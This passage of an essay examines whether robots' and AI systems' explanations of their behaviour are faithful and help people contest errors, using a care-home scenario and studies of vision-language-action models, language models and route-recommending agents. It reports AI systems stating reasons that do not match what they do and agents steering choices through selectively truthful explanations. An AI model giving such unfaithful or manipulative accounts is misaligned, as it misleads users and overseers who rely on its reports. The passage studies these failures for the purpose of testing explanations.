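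Designers also choose what the explanation says, so they can emphasise the software's part or the user's and leave out their own. Lima and colleagues connect this with "agency laundering", Rubel and colleagues' term for distancing oneself from a morally suspect act by letting an algorithm perform it. Air Canada tried this when its chatbot misled a passenger about fares, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions" (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*). The passenger still won compensation. The chatbot had given wrong information, not a reason for a decision, so the case is evidence that companies blame their software but not that explanations help them shift the blame.

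The Air Canada case also raises the question of why it matters whom the public blames if the law can hold the company responsible. Lima and colleagues reply that public opinion influences lawmakers, and that people may resist laws that depart too far from their sense of who is at fault. This effect is slow and indirect, and probably small in a case like a missed lunch.

They would still let systems explain themselves, but they prefer models that people can understand directly to models that need an explanation afterwards. They want developers to test whether explanations give people a false sense of control. They also want laws that assign duties to developers and users in advance, since companies could otherwise argue that their explanations prove good conduct and make regulation unnecessary. Another suggestion, which would be easy to adopt, is for the system to state that it isn't an agent.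 The robot might say, "The home's software judged that you were uncomfortable," without using "I".

### The worker nearest the robot

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the people who designed and deployed the system.

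Pi and colleagues give an example from Detroit, where a false facial-recognition match led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and defended the technology. Similarly, the insurer UnitedHealth answered complaints about denied care by saying that its software only advised human decision-makers. Pi and colleagues note that blaming the human is sometimes fair. A detective can check a match before making an arrest, and has a duty to do so.

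In the dining room, the care worker is the person most likely to be blamed. If she accepts the robot's explanation and keeps away, the manager can say that the robot gave its reason and she should have questioned it. If she goes over to check every time, the robot saves her no work. Her position may also get worse over time. A study by Wright, which Azeem and colleagues cite, found that robots meant to relieve elder care workers increased their workload and reduced their skills.

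The robot's explanation can harm the worker if others treat it as a warning she ignored, or protect her if the record shows that the robot presented a guess as a fact. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had the time to check, the authority to overrule the robot, and some idea of how often it was wrong, none of which the explanation gave her.

### What happened when people fought back

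If the main problems are institutional, people who challenge AI systems should end up challenging institutions. Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which someone made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation. They chose these from 87 candidates from a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the press. None involves a care robot, but one concerns a robot taxi and several concern benefits or home care.

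Public-interest groups took part in 31 of the cases, affected individuals in 25, unions and other groups of workers or professionals in 14, and regulators in 12. Affected individuals acted alone in only two cases. The Air Canada passenger brought one, and a McDonald's customer brought the other over the alleged recording of voiceprints at a drive-through. The McDonald's case ended in dismissal.

What people challenged in these cases supports the structural critics. In 30 cases they challenged institutional practices, such as how an organisation bought or supervised a system. In 24 they challenged the system's design, and in 15 its outputs. Only three cases were about outputs alone. But the researchers looked for well-documented, high-impact disputes, and small disputes rarely get into the press, so we can't infer from these counts how most complaints go.

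Organisations resisted in six ways:

- They denied responsibility. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that employers made the hiring decisions.
- They denied or played down the harm. In its first report to regulators, the robot-taxi company Cruise left out key details of how its car had dragged a pedestrian.
- They tried to restrict who could complain, and where. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI said that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York.
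- They defended the software. Officials in Arkansas called a tool for allocating home care "much more objective" than human assessors.
- They withheld information. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret.
- They made small or slow concessions. Amazon appealed against a French fine of €32 million for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers, and kept up the practice in the meantime.

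The fine on Amazon also suggests that Doğan and colleagues exaggerate when they describe a "regulatory vacuum." Rules and regulators often exist, but enforcement can be slow.

Organisations abandoned the system in 16 cases. Policy or institutional practice changed in some way in 15, and in seven the affected people got compensation or had their losses reversed. Some cases had more than one of these outcomes. The numbers are rough, since the researchers coded a lawsuit over wages as having led to compensation but describe it as ongoing in their summary.

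The Arkansas case is the closest to the care home. In 2016 the state's tool sharply cut home care hours for nearly half of recipients, though officials pointed out that others had gained hours. Recipients and legal aid groups sued, and evidence that the state had to disclose showed that the tool assigned too few hours and ignored certain medical conditions. The state lost in court, replaced the tool in 2019, and in 2023 agreed to pay damages and give detailed explanations of any future cuts. The recipients won these explanations at the end of the case, partly because a court could make the state disclose evidence.

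In 2012, people in Idaho sued the state after it used a secret formula to cut their care budgets. They argued that because they couldn't examine the formula, the state had denied them any real chance to challenge the cuts. The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the state in contempt for failing to do so, and the work was still unfinished in 2026.

Other disputes ended within months. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, after protests and legal threats. Pi and colleagues attribute such quick results to harm that people could easily trace to one decision and to an alternative that was easy to adopt, here the grades that teachers had already given. The resident has neither advantage, because her harm consists of many small departures and the alternative to the robot is a member of staff whom the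 home may not have.

### Five structural questions

Murray-Rust and colleagues describe most work on explaining AI as technical, narrow and disconnected from any possibility of change. By "narrow" they mean that it covers the inside of a model but not the setting in which people use it. They contrast seeing into a system with seeing across it, which for the care home's robot would require the contract, the staffing plan and the terms on which the supplier keeps the residents' data.

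| Question | What an explanation can reveal | What it cannot change | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour counts as normal? | That the software takes an averted gaze for discomfort | The data and labels from which it learned this | The model developer and the manufacturer, if they design and test with autistic people |
| Who sets the priorities? | Which rule the robot followed | Who had a say in the rule | The home's managers, with residents and staff |
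| Should a robot be there at all? | What the robot can't do | The decision to buy it, and the number of care workers | The home's owners and funders, or an inspectorate |
| Who profits from the interaction? | That the robot records conversations or promotes a service | The contract and the business model | The home when it buys or renews, or lawmakers |
| Who bears the errors? | That an error occurred, and how | Who misses lunch, loses a job or pays | The home and its suppliers through their contracts, or courts and lawmakers |

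The home could set priorities using Ng's menu of approved rules, as long as residents help write the menu.

The hardest question to raise through a robot's explanation is whether the robot should be there. Any explanation of why it left the table starts from the assumption that a robot should have come to it. The resident might accept the whole explanation and still want a person to cut up her food, because lunch is the only time of day when somebody sits down with her.

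Profit can influence a robot's explanations as well as its behaviour. Doğan and colleagues worry that companies may care more about engagement than fairness, and that commercial interests will shape what robots tell people. Suppose the manufacturer charges the home by the hour of conversation. The robot's explanation "I stayed because you seemed lonely" could accurately describe what the software did that afternoon, but it leaves out why somebody designed the software to look for loneliness.

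A weakness of the structural view is that it offers the resident very little today. Reforming the supply chain won't get her food cut up this week, but correcting a note in the user model might. A manager could even use the argument as an excuse, saying that the model company is responsible for the problem and nothing can be done locally.

### From complaints to new rules

Defenders of explanations can reply that individual cases reveal structural problems. The resident hears why the robot left and complains, other residents do the same, and eventually somebody notices the pattern. Pi and colleagues partly support this, because they recommend collecting reports so that incidents that seem isolated can become evidence of systemic harm. In one of their cases, families and public-interest groups brought several similar lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots had allegedly harmed teenagers.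 The company restricted minors' use of its chats before any of the lawsuits was resolved.

Suppose a robot visits each of a care home's 40 residents equally often and leaves early on 5% of its visits overall. If four residents who often look away account for half of the early departures, the robot leaves them early on 25% of visits and everyone else on about 3%, even though the overall rate sounds acceptable. None of the four can see this from her own table. Even a perfect explanation of each departure wouldn't show it, because the pattern appears only when someone compares residents.

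The home needs comparable records to make the comparison, and tailored explanations make the records harder to compare. One resident hears "I am giving you space", another hears "I'll be back soon", and a third gets no explanation because her user model records that she dislikes being disturbed. These sound like three different events, so the robot has to log one standard reason for each departure, alongside whatever it tells the person. It also has to log visits that nobody complains about, since residents who can't speak, or are afraid of annoying the staff, would otherwise be missing from the figures. The home doesn't need to record who is autistic, because it can group the visits by whether the person looked away.

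Someone also has to make the comparison. A single home may have too few such residents to show a convincing pattern. The supplier could combine data from hundreds of homes, but it has a commercial reason not to look. An inspectorate or an advocacy group could do it if it had a right to the data. The Arkansas and Idaho cases suggest that organisations won't always hand over such information voluntarily.

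The records should also begin before the robot arrives. Lima and colleagues build on Cobbe, Lee and Singh's framework for keeping automated decisions reviewable, which covers the whole process from commissioning to later investigations. At commissioning, an organisation writes down what problem the system is meant to solve and how it will affect people. If the log starts only when the robot is switched on, investigators can use it to find that the robot neglects four residents, but not whether anyone considered hiring another care worker instead.

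Finally, somebody needs the power to act on the pattern and must follow up to check the result. Pi and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate stage of any challenge, because organisations often delay or dilute changes they have agreed to. If an inspector orders the home to stop its robot from leaving people who look away, she should return in three months and compare the departures again, because the supplier may have updated the language model in the meantime.

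## Do robots' explanations report what caused the behaviour?

An inspector who compares a robot's departures across residents relies on the reason logged for each one. If the log gives discomfort as the reason, but the robot left because another table had called it, she will order changes to the discomfort detector and the departures will continue. The resident would also waste her corrections and complaints on the wrong cause.

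Doğan and colleagues, who support tailoring explanations to users, acknowledge that little research has explored how to do this while keeping the explanations faithful to the underlying model. They also warn of "performative rationalisations" written after the fact. Researchers still disagree about whether designers can add faithfulness to explanations that already suit their listeners, or have to design the robot itself to produce faithful explanations, as Arnold and colleagues do.

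A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. A robot might tell a resident, "I left because my software classified you as uncomfortable." If that classification made the robot leave, the explanation is faithful even if she was comfortable. This kind of explanation is the most useful to her because it lets her see the mistake.

### Reading the reason off the rule that acted

A robot with written rules can report the rule and the comparison that selected its action, as the shopping robot does. This design guarantees that the answer is true, because no separate step could introduce a different reason.

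But the guarantee covers only the planner's decisions, and other parts of a robot can override the planner. In the dining room, a collision sensor might make the robot back away from the table just before the planner decides to leave. The planner's reason would then correctly explain its decision but not why the robot moved.

A true report can also leave the listener with a false belief. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, because they may rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short. The robot's explanation of its route through the lounge did this, because it didn't correct the resident's mistaken belief about the lounge time.

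A planner can report the costs it uses, but not why somebody chose them. That reason may matter most to the resident if the manufacturer profits from the choice. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) therefore developed planner explanations that include the designer's goals.

### Reconstructing the reason from logs

Many robots combine separate modules for tasks such as planning, navigation and speech, and no single rule explains what the modules do together. But the modules record log entries, which software can use to trace the robot's behaviour back to a cause. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built such a system for TIAGo, a home-assistance robot. TIAGo could move between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend a pizza from the available ingredients, and a planner turned requests into sequences of these skills.

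HEXAR gives each of these five modules its own explainer. The speech explainer needs only a fixed template because it covers a single fault, running out of time in a long sentence. For requests for help, a causal model works out what would have had to be different for the request to succeed. LIME ranks the ingredients behind a pizza recommendation, and language models explain the plan and the navigation logs. When someone asks a question, a selector checks whether a skill failed or the plan was invalid, and if so uses that module's explainer. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

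The researchers compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers. They staged 20 situations, for instance by putting obstacles in the robot's way or giving it a faulty plan, and ran each with three instructions. They asked three questions about each of the 60 recordings, which gave 180 explanations per method.

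| Method | Named the real cause | Included a false statement | Named the cause and nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The merged version gave the correct cause nearly as often as HEXAR but added many false claims. In one situation, the robot couldn't move because it was charging. The merged version gave this reason but also falsely stated that the plan had been wrong. A more detailed explanation therefore doesn't necessarily make a robot more open about its behaviour.

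The researchers staged the faults, so they knew the real causes and didn't have to judge answers by plausibility. But the staging made the task easier than it would be in the dining room. Each situation belonged to one module, and when a skill had failed, the selector only had to look up which one. It chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases. When the robot misreads a resident, however, every module reports success. HEXAR could correctly repeat from the log that the discomfort estimate exceeded the threshold, but explaining the estimate itself might require an approximation such as LIME.

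No users took part, and three co-authors scored the answers, though they did not know which method had produced them. Love and colleagues also note that the quality of the explanations depends on what the robot's modules record. For example, no explainer can find a collision that the collision sensor did not log.

### Having a language model write the reason

A language model can write a reason for anything the robot did, whether or not the cause was recorded, so the reason may be false. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces its explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it reached those answers.

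Such explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other models saw a tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

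(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the score is 8/30, or about 0.27. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers, so the tested models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

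However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A manager who had read only the first answer would have wrongly concluded that the model followed that principle.

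Developers are trying to tie robots' explanations more closely to the causes of their behaviour. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that runs what-if questions through a simulator before explaining what a self-driving car did. This raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7% for every model tested. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for naming the factors that influenced its answer and leaving out the ones that didn't. To apply that reward, developers first need to find out which factors influenced the answer.

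### Changing the stated cause

The basic test is to change the stated cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the behaviour changes. In an invented example, the care home has recordings of 100 times the robot left and gave discomfort as the reason. Testers change the gaze reading in each recording from "avoiding contact" to "not avoiding contact" and replay it through the robot's software. The robot stays in 38 of the replays.

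In those 38 cases the gaze reading affected the robot's behaviour, but perhaps not through the discomfort estimate. The robot might leave whenever it loses sight of a face. The other 62 explanations could still be true, because the robot cited discomfort rather than gaze, and a resident's posture may have kept the discomfort estimate high. The testers should therefore overwrite the estimate itself.

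Several causes may also each have been enough. If another table had called the robot at the same moment, it might have left whatever it estimated. The testers can check this by removing the call as well, alone and together with the discomfort. Their results might look like this:

| Departures | Discomfort removed | Call removed | Both removed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Stays | Not needed | Not needed | Discomfort made the difference, perhaps together with something else |
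| 20 | Leaves | Leaves | Stays | Either cause was enough, so the explanation is incomplete |
| 22 | Leaves | Stays | Stays | The call was the cause, so the explanation is false |
| 6 | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Something else was enough, and the role of discomfort is unknown |

Someone who had changed only the gaze reading might have rejected 62 explanations, although only 22 are clearly false.

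The replays also have to be reliable. If the robot stays in 10 of 100 replays with nothing changed, up to about ten of the 38 may have nothing to do with the gaze reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can give different outputs for the same input, and that a change as trivial as a missing comma can alter the output. Testers should repeat each replay and also try changes that should not affect the result.

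### Robots that write their reasoning before they act

Some newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Several of these models write out their reasoning before they produce a movement, and this text looks like an explanation. Testers can also replace the written reasoning without changing the scene.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models' stated intentions with how they drove in a simulator. ORION's stated intentions matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, while the match for Alpamayo v1.5 fell as low as 13%. ORION's explanations seem better on this measure.

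The replacements suggested the opposite. When the researchers gave ORION a text that had once accompanied braking, it planned to travel less far at 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, at 81.4%, and the word "depicts" repeated had a larger one, at 90.4%. The text influenced the car, but not through its meaning. ORION's reasoning and driving matched because both responded to the same images. *Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a simpler test, which cuts a robot's reasoning short and measures how far its action changes. Given the ORION result, that test can't show whether the meaning of the text mattered.

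Alpamayo v1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. As a control, the researchers reinserted each model's own text, and the planned paths did not change.

A strong visual signal could hide this influence, just as the call from another table could hide the effect of discomfort. When given the inserted message that the road was clear, Alpamayo v1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, but it always stopped for a car that blocked the lane. The crashes also show a drawback of faithfulness, because a robot that acts on its stated reasons will do so even when they are mistaken. The simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo, so the effects may be smaller on real roads.

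Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested a household model, DeepThinkVLA, on a simulated robot arm. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and did not detectably move in the rest. Where the gripper did not move, the arm may not have reached the object yet, but this explains the opposite movements less well. After the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

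The researchers also replaced the model's reasoning in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none, and none of these differences was statistically significant. In a larger test, they steered the model towards correct reasoning as it wrote. This raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. The same method reduced Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate on 300 difficult driving clips from 15.3% to 10.7%. A supplier could therefore make a robot's statements much more accurate, and its behaviour might improve or stay the same, depending on the model.

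Even the same model can give different results in different tasks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that correct reasoning did help DeepThinkVLA considerably when only language specified the goal. So a care home can't infer from a test on fetching cups that the reasons its robot gives for leaving people are faithful.

Testers can also change the scene and check whether a model's reasoning and planned path both respond properly. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Their own model, which they had trained to keep its reasoning consistent with the scene and its actions, responded properly in both respects in 7.6% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%. Another planner wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then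 sped up. The figures are only a rough guide, since none of the models had trained on generated images and another AI model judged the answers. Foutter and colleagues add that consistency does not guarantee faithfulness, because a model can write consistent reasons without using them to compute its action.

A model that understands a scene may still not choose a matching action. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which visible things affected a car, which could soon affect it and which were irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Models that answered better did not tend to produce more accurate paths when the researchers described a change to the scene.

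These experiments show that a close match between an explanation and the behaviour is weak evidence that the explanation gives the real cause of the behaviour. None of them involved a robot explaining a judgement about someone's feelings.

### Different accounts of one departure

Suppose the robot explains to three people why it left. It tells the resident, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." It tells a technician that the discomfort estimate was 0.66 and the threshold was 0.6. It tells the resident's daughter, "Your mother wanted to be alone." The resident's version harmlessly leaves out the figures. The daughter's version presents a guess about the resident's discomfort as a fact about what she wanted, which nothing in the robot's record supports.

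Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model that puts a faithful explanation into everyday words may over-interpret it, drop parts of it or invent causes. They recommend fixed output formats and a verification step. Listeners may not notice the errors and may even prefer the faulty explanation, as when most participants preferred the unsupported answer about the father's medication.

The home could require the robot to check every version of its explanation against the same record, which the software writes as the robot acts. The record would hold the sensor readings, the estimates, the rule and any competing tasks, much of which an accident investigator would also need. A version could leave out detail, but it could name only causes that appear in the record, and it would have to present any guess as a guess. It could leave out a cause that changed what the robot did only if privacy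 required it, and the robot would then have to say that it couldn't give the full reason.

This check can't ensure that the record is true. If a language model also writes the entry "left because of discomfort", the versions may all agree but be wrong, so the home still needs the replays.

The check would also miss explanations that mislead without saying anything false. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 people to choose a route on a map that showed travel times. Software agents then recommended another route, usually a longer one, and the participants chose again. One agent gave a long, entirely truthful lecture on topics such as topography and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with slower ones. These two agents each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an agent that cited formulas and 18%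 for one that flattered. Forty-four of the 50 participants changed their route at least once.

The participants had no real journey to make, so they may have given way more easily than drivers would. But researchers recommend contrastive explanations because people like them, which makes the selective comparison worrying. Contrastive explanations are safer when the listener chooses the contrast. If the resident asks why the robot left rather than stayed, the robot has to say something about staying. A robot that chooses the contrast itself can say that it left instead of crowding her, and nobody considers that it could have asked her what she wanted.

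Masters and colleagues recommend that designers present only relevant information, let users make their own comparisons, avoid human-like features and provide the full data behind a decision on request. They tested an agent that followed this advice but still recommended the wrong route. The agent listed the routes by speed in a table and changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time.

### Contesting the explanation itself

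A resident who doubts a robot's explanation can start by comparing it with others the robot has given. If the robot gave her daughter a different reason, or gave another reason for a similar departure yesterday, she has grounds for a review even if she knows nothing about software. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) supports this approach. Doctored explanations of text classifications fooled people in its experiment with 200 participants, but software could find inconsistencies among them using only basic knowledge of the model.

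She can also ask the robot what would have made it stay. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests language models in a similar way by checking whether the change a model names actually reverses its decision. If the robot names her gaze but still leaves in a replay with the gaze reading corrected, its answer was false. She could try this at the table by looking at the robot, but the home should run the test, because she shouldn't have to make eye contact to check the robot's answer.

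She also shouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her. Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that deceptive explanations can also result from technical limits, people's biases and an organisation's priorities.

If she is right, sending the robot back to her table isn't enough. The home should correct the record and tell her daughter and any care workers who heard the false version. It should also remove anything the robot has since added to her user model because of that version.

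### What would settle the question for one robot

The care home can't rely on tests of other robots, but it could have someone independent of the supplier test its own. The tester would replay a sample of ordinary acts, including some that nobody complained about, and change the stated causes one at a time and together. The home and the supplier should agree beforehand what counts as a pass. They should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes a model, because the result can differ between versions. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, replacing the reasoning had only a third to a fifth as much effect in an earlier version of Alpamayo as in v1.5.

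If the stated causes hold up and the versions agree, the resident can rely on the robot's reasons when she corrects it or complains, and it makes sense to adapt the wording to her. If either condition fails, the robot should stop giving reasons and say only what it did and whom she can ask. If a supplier refuses to allow the replays, the home should tell residents that nobody has verified the robot's reasons.

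## Do tailored explanations help people notice errors?

Even if the care home's robot passes the replays and gives true reasons, those reasons protect the resident only if someone who hears them notices when the robot has made a mistake. Doğan and colleagues hold that tailoring explanations supports contestability. That is true only if people who get tailored explanations catch more of the robot's errors, rather than just liking the explanations more. Liking the explanations could even do harm, if people who are pleased with a robot stop checking it.

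Researchers can test whether tailored explanations help people notice errors by making a robot give bad advice on purpose and measuring how often people accept it, known as the rate of inappropriate compliance. This rate can mislead on its own, because someone who rejects all the robot's advice gets the best possible score, zero. A good test also measures how often people reject correct advice.

### A car that gave wrong directions

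Of the experiments described here, only the one in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) combined personalised explanations with planted errors. The work dates from a 2024 conference.

Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven city grid, where roadblocks left one best route to each goal. At every junction the software suggested a turn and explained why, and the participant chose which way to go. About 30% of the time, the software suggested the opposite of the best turn.

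Each explanation was a sentence, a feature-importance map or a decision tree. A sentence might give a reason, such as that a road was shorter or that a crash blocked the other one. A feature-importance map was a picture of the street with coloured patches over the parts that supposedly mattered. A decision tree was a flow chart of true-or-false checks that ended in a turn. Whenever the advice was wrong, the explanation referred to an outside factor, such as the weather, the radio or the president's motorcade. The researchers told participants beforehand that the software was malfunctioning if it relied on such factors, and that they should then do the opposite of what it suggested.

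In the first study, 30 people made three trips with each type of explanation. They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps (p = 0.002). Decision trees took the longest to read, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them, perhaps because a flow chart makes it easier to see what they missed. Asking people only for their favourite type would not have revealed this advantage. People did not perform best with the type they preferred.

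### Balancing what people like against what helps them

Silva and colleagues therefore built software that tracks both. After each junction, it asks the participant whether she would like more explanations of the type she has just seen, and it records whether she took the best turn. From her answers it computes d_P, a set of probabilities for showing each type according to her preferences. From her turns it computes d_T, a set of probabilities based on how well she does with each type. The balanced method mixes the two:

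d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

The weight λ depends on a neural network's prediction of which way the participant will go and how probable that is. λ equals that probability if the network predicts the best turn, and 1 minus that probability if it predicts a wrong turn. So the software follows her preferences when she is likely to get the turn right, and otherwise favours the type of explanation that has helped her most.

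Take an invented driver who likes maps but does best with sentences.

| | Sentence | Map | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences, d_P | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Her performance, d_T | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mix if she will probably turn correctly (λ = 0.9) | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Mix if she will probably turn wrongly (λ = 0.1) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The 0.24 in the third row, for example, is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60. Her chance of seeing a map falls from 64% to 16% when the software predicts that she will make a mistake.

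In the second study, 60 people each made three trips with the balanced method and three with one alternative. When the software chose explanations by preference alone, participants said more often than with the balanced method that they wanted to see that type again (p = 0.02), but they accepted more wrong advice (p = 0.02) and took longer routes (p = 0.04). They also accepted more wrong advice when the software chose types at random (p = 0.03).

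However, the balanced method did no better than giving everyone sentences (p = 0.87 for wrong advice accepted) or choosing by performance alone (p = 0.15). Silva and colleagues view the matching result with sentences favourably, because the balanced method did as well as the best type of explanation without anyone having to identify that type beforehand. This could be useful for a new task. But a designer who already has a good standard explanation may gain nothing from personalising it, at least for users like these.

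These results are tentative. Only 12 people took part in each comparison, apart from 24 in the comparison with performance alone, so a comparison that found no difference could easily have missed a real one. In the second study, five of the 20 reported statistical tests were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. But the five p-values lie between 0.018 and 0.038, and none would pass a strict correction for 20 tests, which requires a value below 0.0025. The finding about preferences is best treated as a warning that should be tested in a larger study.

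### From the road to the dining room

The balanced method works only when the system has the right answer. In the simulator, the software could always identify the best turn, even when it recommended the opposite, so it could detect when a participant was about to go wrong. A care-home robot that has misread the resident doesn't have the right answer, because if it did, it would stay at her table. It could learn which explanations had helped people only afterwards, from the errors they had caught and reported.

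It matters even more that participants knew a remark about the radio meant bad advice. The experiment therefore tested how well they could spot a known signal in three formats. An explanation such as "You seemed uncomfortable" contains no such signal and sounds equally sensible whether or not it is true.

A listener can notice a robot's error from its explanation only if the explanation includes a claim she can check against something she knows. If the robot tells a care worker, "I left because she looked away from me", and the care worker knows that this resident looks away to concentrate, she can spot the mistake. If the robot says only "I am giving her space", she has nothing to check. Tailoring could help by giving each listener the detail she is best placed to judge. It could also make errors harder to notice, if the robot shortens its explanation for a busy care worker and leaves out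 that the resident looked away. The study by Silva and colleagues doesn't show which is more likely, because they wrote all the explanations by hand and personalised only the type of explanation. They also had no group without explanations, so their results don't show whether any type was better than no explanation.

People who notice an error do not always act on it. Some participants recognised a faulty explanation but followed the advice anyway, because the suggested turn pointed towards the goal and they hoped it would be right this time.

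### Better ratings from people who may not have noticed

Most other user studies measured what people thought of the explanations. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis from Delft, also measured results. In a simulation lasting about five minutes, 46 people each led a rescue team and decided what a robot should do about survivors and obstacles. The robot gave one group explanations in styles that an earlier survey had found to suit a team leader, and gave the other group explanations in randomly chosen styles.

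The tailored group rated the robot higher on trust (5.32 against 4.84) and understandability, and was more satisfied with its explanations. But the groups did not differ significantly in the share of survivors they saved (36.2% against 34.4%), and they were about equally aware of the situation around them. The tailored group followed the robot's advice less often on average (4.70 times against 6.17), although the medians in the thesis show the opposite. Even if the drop is real, the count doesn't separate good advice from bad, so these leaders may have been more alert or may have ignored useful help.

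Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, another Delft thesis, relied on ratings alone. GPT-4o rewrote explanations of a robot's navigation failures for experts and non-experts, at three lengths. Three language models, including GPT-4o itself, then rated them on a scale from 1 to 7. Rewriting for non-experts raised the score for suitability to that audience from 4.10 to at least 5.52, while the accuracy score fell from 6.51 to between 6.28 and 6.45. Seventeen roboticists compared expert versions with the originals and found several of them clearer, but no non-experts read the versions written for them.

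Two studies of robots that explain their movements suggest that such ratings reveal little about errors, although neither study tailored its explanations to individuals. In *Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025), a mobile robot described what it saw and announced a change of route. Two-thirds of the 30 students and faculty members said the explanations increased their trust. But the language model was instructed to end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice", so the announcement of the new route didn't come from the robot's planner. People could have trusted the robot more because of a statement unrelated to where it was going.

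Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a robot guide dog that made short spoken comments. Twelve people followed it along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks. People who were more satisfied with the comments also trusted the robot more (the correlation was 0.95, where 1 is the maximum). The version with the highest average ratings described obstacles and the planned route at a moderate pace. It was also one of two versions that sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. One sighted participant remarked on such a mismatch. Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite, and one added that "it wasn't guessing". The study used only questionnaires, so it doesn't show how many of the false announcements anyone noticed.

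### Which errors people notice by themselves

People often react to a robot's mistakes even when the robot gives no explanation. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports that people outside the laboratory reacted to 98% of a robot's errors. For 58% of the errors, they also volunteered information about what had gone wrong. After several errors, people physically stepped in to help in 69% of the interactions, but in 46% they disengaged, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away.

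People also object to a robot's mistake when they know the right answer and have something to lose. According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, a robot called Robovie misstated how many items each of 40 students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

The resident, too, can tell at once that the robot has made a mistake, and an explanation mainly helps her work out which one. But the care worker across the room and the daughter who visits on Sunday might not notice at all, because a robot leaving a table looks normal to them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a survey of 33 people about household robots, found that people were more likely to want an explanation when the robot's behaviour surprised them, so the care worker may never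 ask for one.

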